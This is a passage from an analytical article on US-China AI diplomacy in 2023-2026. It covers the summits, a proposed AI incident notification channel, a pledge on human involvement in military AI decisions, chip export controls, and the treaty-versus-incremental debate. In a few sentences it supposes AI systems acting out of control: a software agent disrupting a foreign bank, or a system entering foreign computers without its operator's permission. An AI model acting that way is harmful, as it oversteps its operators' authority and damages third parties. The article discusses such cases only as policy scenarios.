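| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | AI guardrails discussed, nothing signed | Trump, to reporters |
| September 2026 | Trade talks in New York, then Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments |
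| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television |

### Two beginnings

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. At the talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

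In Lima that November, the leaders agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording Lonergan quotes. This is still probably the clearest commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing, although they included no way to verify it.

AI came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) describes the friction around the summit: American companies were complaining that Chinese rivals used the output of American models to build cheaper ones, and Beijing had just ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion takeover of the AI start-up Manus. TNW reported that the summit did not produce the signed text "everyone was watching for".

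The present talks grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that four days later China's commerce ministry announced the two sides' "first dialogue" on AI within their trade consultations. The ministry may have meant only the first within the trade talks. Even so, the Geneva process had produced so little that two new teams were starting again 28 months later.

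Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, with the next exchange "by November 2026" according to the White House and "in November 2026" according to China's State Council. According to Berkowitz, the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology, "Super Intelligence (SI)", but the Chinese announcement calls it "AI".

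Neither leader presented this as a step towards limits. On the day of the main talks, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, as quoted by Lonergan, instead emphasised that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent misuse.

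The September summit also produced a separate military agreement. China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

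### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reports. He still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and did not say it had opened.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They also had tariffs, farm exports, Iran and oil shipments to discuss, so they can have spent only a small part of the hour on AI.

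It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a date, a list of participants or any results for a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry publicised the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, a video conference on 13 November. A full AI session that went well would probably have received at least a brief mention too.

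The reports of agreed "minimum guardrails" rest on an interview Trump gave NBC after the meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails. He also said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Supporting the idea does not amount to agreeing on any guardrails, so headlines that reported an agreement went further than Trump did. Still, the remark is a small change from September, when he wanted to leave everything as it was.

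Bessent described a more definite pledge on CNBC the next day, but gave two versions of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The difference matters because warships already carry defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor may be too slow. A rule about "any" decision would forbid that, while a rule about "major" operations would allow it, along with most uses of autonomous drones, until somebody decided what counts as major. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in every strike.

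The Shenzhen pledge covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement but contains fewer identifiable commitments. In more general remarks in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

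### What an incident channel needs

A channel is more than a telephone number. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that it would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. With those in place, he thinks, it could help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, even if the two governments do not trust each other. Very little of the design is public:

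| Part | What it settles | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Which events belong on the channel | The phrases "AI incidents" and "SI incidents" |
| Reporting threshold | How bad an event must be | Bessent's descriptions: "serious", or a possible threat to national security |
| Staff on both sides | Who sends and who receives | No office or official named |
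| Deadline | How soon a government must report | Nothing |
| Expected response | What the other government does next | Nothing |

The two governments may have settled some of this in private, and would have good reason not to publish a duty officer's contact details. But companies and armed forces must know what to report before a government can pass it on, so the definition and threshold can't stay secret for long if the channel is to work.

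Defining "incident" is the hardest part, because each government has complaints it wants to raise. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the channel, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. If the definition included deliberate acts such as the alleged copying, officials would use the channel to trade accusations, and their counterparts would soon stop answering.

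Limiting the channel to accidents would avoid that, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an event was an accident. Defining an incident by what people can observe would be more practical. For example, each government could promise to report any AI system that had entered foreign computers without its operator's permission, whatever the cause.

A threshold based on national security has a similar weakness. Hugging Face is a private company, and an official who heard about July's break-in on the first morning might reasonably have decided that national security was not at stake. But if the threshold were very low, a duty officer would receive dozens of trivial notices a week and start to skim them.

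It isn't clear which part of each government should staff the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it as economic officials, but China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI, and the two militaries have their own telephone link. If a Chinese naval drone fired on an American ship, officers would probably use the military link, but it isn't obvious who in Washington should call whom if an American company's software agent disrupted a Chinese bank. The two governments need to decide this beforehand, because otherwise each office will assume that another is dealing with it.

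Lim and Kok also say the plan lacks private-sector involvement. The US government can warn China only about what it knows, and AI companies will usually know first. A company that has lost control of a system may call its lawyers instead of the government. Unless American rules require companies to tell their own government quickly, it could have no warning to send, even with a fully staffed channel.

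A deadline of a few hours would force governments to send a notice before they understood what had happened. That is acceptable if the first notice can be short and a later one can correct it, and if the two sides agree that sending one is not an admission of guilt.

The response could begin with a simple acknowledgement within an hour. The receiving government might also promise to ask questions before retaliating, though nobody could enforce that in a crisis. Regular test messages, like those Washington and Moscow send every hour on their line, would cost almost nothing and would show whether anyone was at the other end.

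There is no public sign that the US-China channel has opened, but this is not yet evidence of failure. About ten weeks have passed since the Washington summit, and the US-Soviet hotline took about that long to open after the two governments signed a memorandum to create it in 1963. That memorandum, however, described the equipment and the cable route.

### Calls that nobody answered

China and the United States have had direct lines of communication for more than 25 years, but the lines have often failed when Washington most wanted to use them. The two governments agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. In May 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin for about a week.

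In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew landed on the island. The US ambassador in Beijing, a retired admiral who knew many Chinese officers, spent hours trying to get anyone to talk to him.

The 2008 military telephone link was more useful, at least when General Milley reportedly used it in 2020. But Beijing cancelled several regular military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and agreed to resume them only at the California summit in November 2023. The refused call during the balloon crisis came between those dates.

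This list probably makes the lines look worse than they are, because refused calls make the news more often than routine conversations. Still, the failures share a pattern that better equipment would not have fixed. American officials wanted to talk in the first hours, while Chinese officials waited for their leaders to decide on a position, which is how Carla Freeman explained the balloon episode.

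A notification channel might suffer less from this delay than a hotline does, because a written notice can be useful even if nobody replies. Officials in Beijing could read an American explanation while they waited for instructions. But if the incident began in China, a Chinese official would need permission to tell the United States that a Chinese AI system had gone wrong, and the leadership might take days to give it. The channel may therefore work reasonably well for American accidents and poorly for Chinese ones, unless the two governments have already approved standard messages that a duty officer can send without asking.

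Another weakness is that the AI dialogue began inside consultations on tariffs. The current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, officials might stop meeting about AI as well. Beijing has suspended military talks before because of disputes over Taiwan.

### Competition in the same week

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that they also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres outside China to get computing power without importing the hardware. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that this remote access had been "curtailed".

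The restrictions could matter far more to the pace of Chinese AI than anything the two leaders said. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own chips. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese companies that lose their rented chips can't easily replace them with domestic ones.

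Washington is already limiting computing power, as a treaty would, but only China's. Bessent told CNBC that the pledge on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. It would presumably also object to a treaty that froze both countries in their current positions, even though Xi speaks warmly of safety.

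Trump was also still rejecting global regulation of AI. EconoTimes reports that he told the APEC leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed it. He spoke to NBC about minimum guardrails the same day. BigGo Finance quotes him as saying that he would not allow strong regulation intended to control and suppress the technology. A government that opposes global regulation can still accept guardrails if they amount to a telephone line and a principle, but it cannot negotiate MIRI's draft treaty.

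### How the predictions have fared

Incrementalists correctly predicted that the two rivals could agree on a channel while they distrusted each other. Bessent proposed the notification system on 20 September, and the leaders had approved it by the 26th despite the distillation accusations. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite the new chip rule. These steps show that the rivalry does not make all cooperation on AI impossible.

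A treaty advocate could have predicted all of this too, since a channel that requires neither side to give anything up is easy to approve. Unlike treaty advocates, incrementalists expect each agreement to make the next one easier, but that mostly did not happen between 2024 and 2026. The Geneva talks had no second round, a new American administration took over, and the dialogue restarted in a different part of each government.

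The best evidence for starting with confidence-building measures is the principle of human control, which expanded from nuclear weapons in 2024 to military decisions in 2026 and survived the change from Biden to Trump. The evidence would be stronger if China had published the Shenzhen pledge in Bessent's words, or if either country's military had changed a procedure because of it.

Treaty advocates predicted that small steps would not change the AI race, and so far they have not. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who thinks the notification system is easily achievable, told Lim and Kok in September that "little will change" in the competition itself. Two months later the United States tightened its chip controls, which it might well have done without any talks.

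The events fit less well with treaty advocates' hope that frightening incidents will make leaders want limits. The Hugging Face break-in was the sort of warning they had been expecting. Lim and Kok write that it made calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards more urgent, and by September prominent people in the industry were calling for a slowdown. But the two presidents responded with an incident channel. A worse incident might move them further, but this one suggests that frightened leaders may start with the smallest measure available.

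The talks also don't show that seeking less than a treaty was a mistake. Neither government has publicly proposed a binding limit to the other, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond to one. A comprehensive treaty was not achievable in 2026 because Trump opposed global rules, and there is no sign that the talks displaced one. It is too early to say whether they will reduce public pressure for limits.

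Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither would have to concede anything to name the officials who will run the incident channel. If they can't name them after three months, it will be hard to argue that the channel is a step toward inspections.
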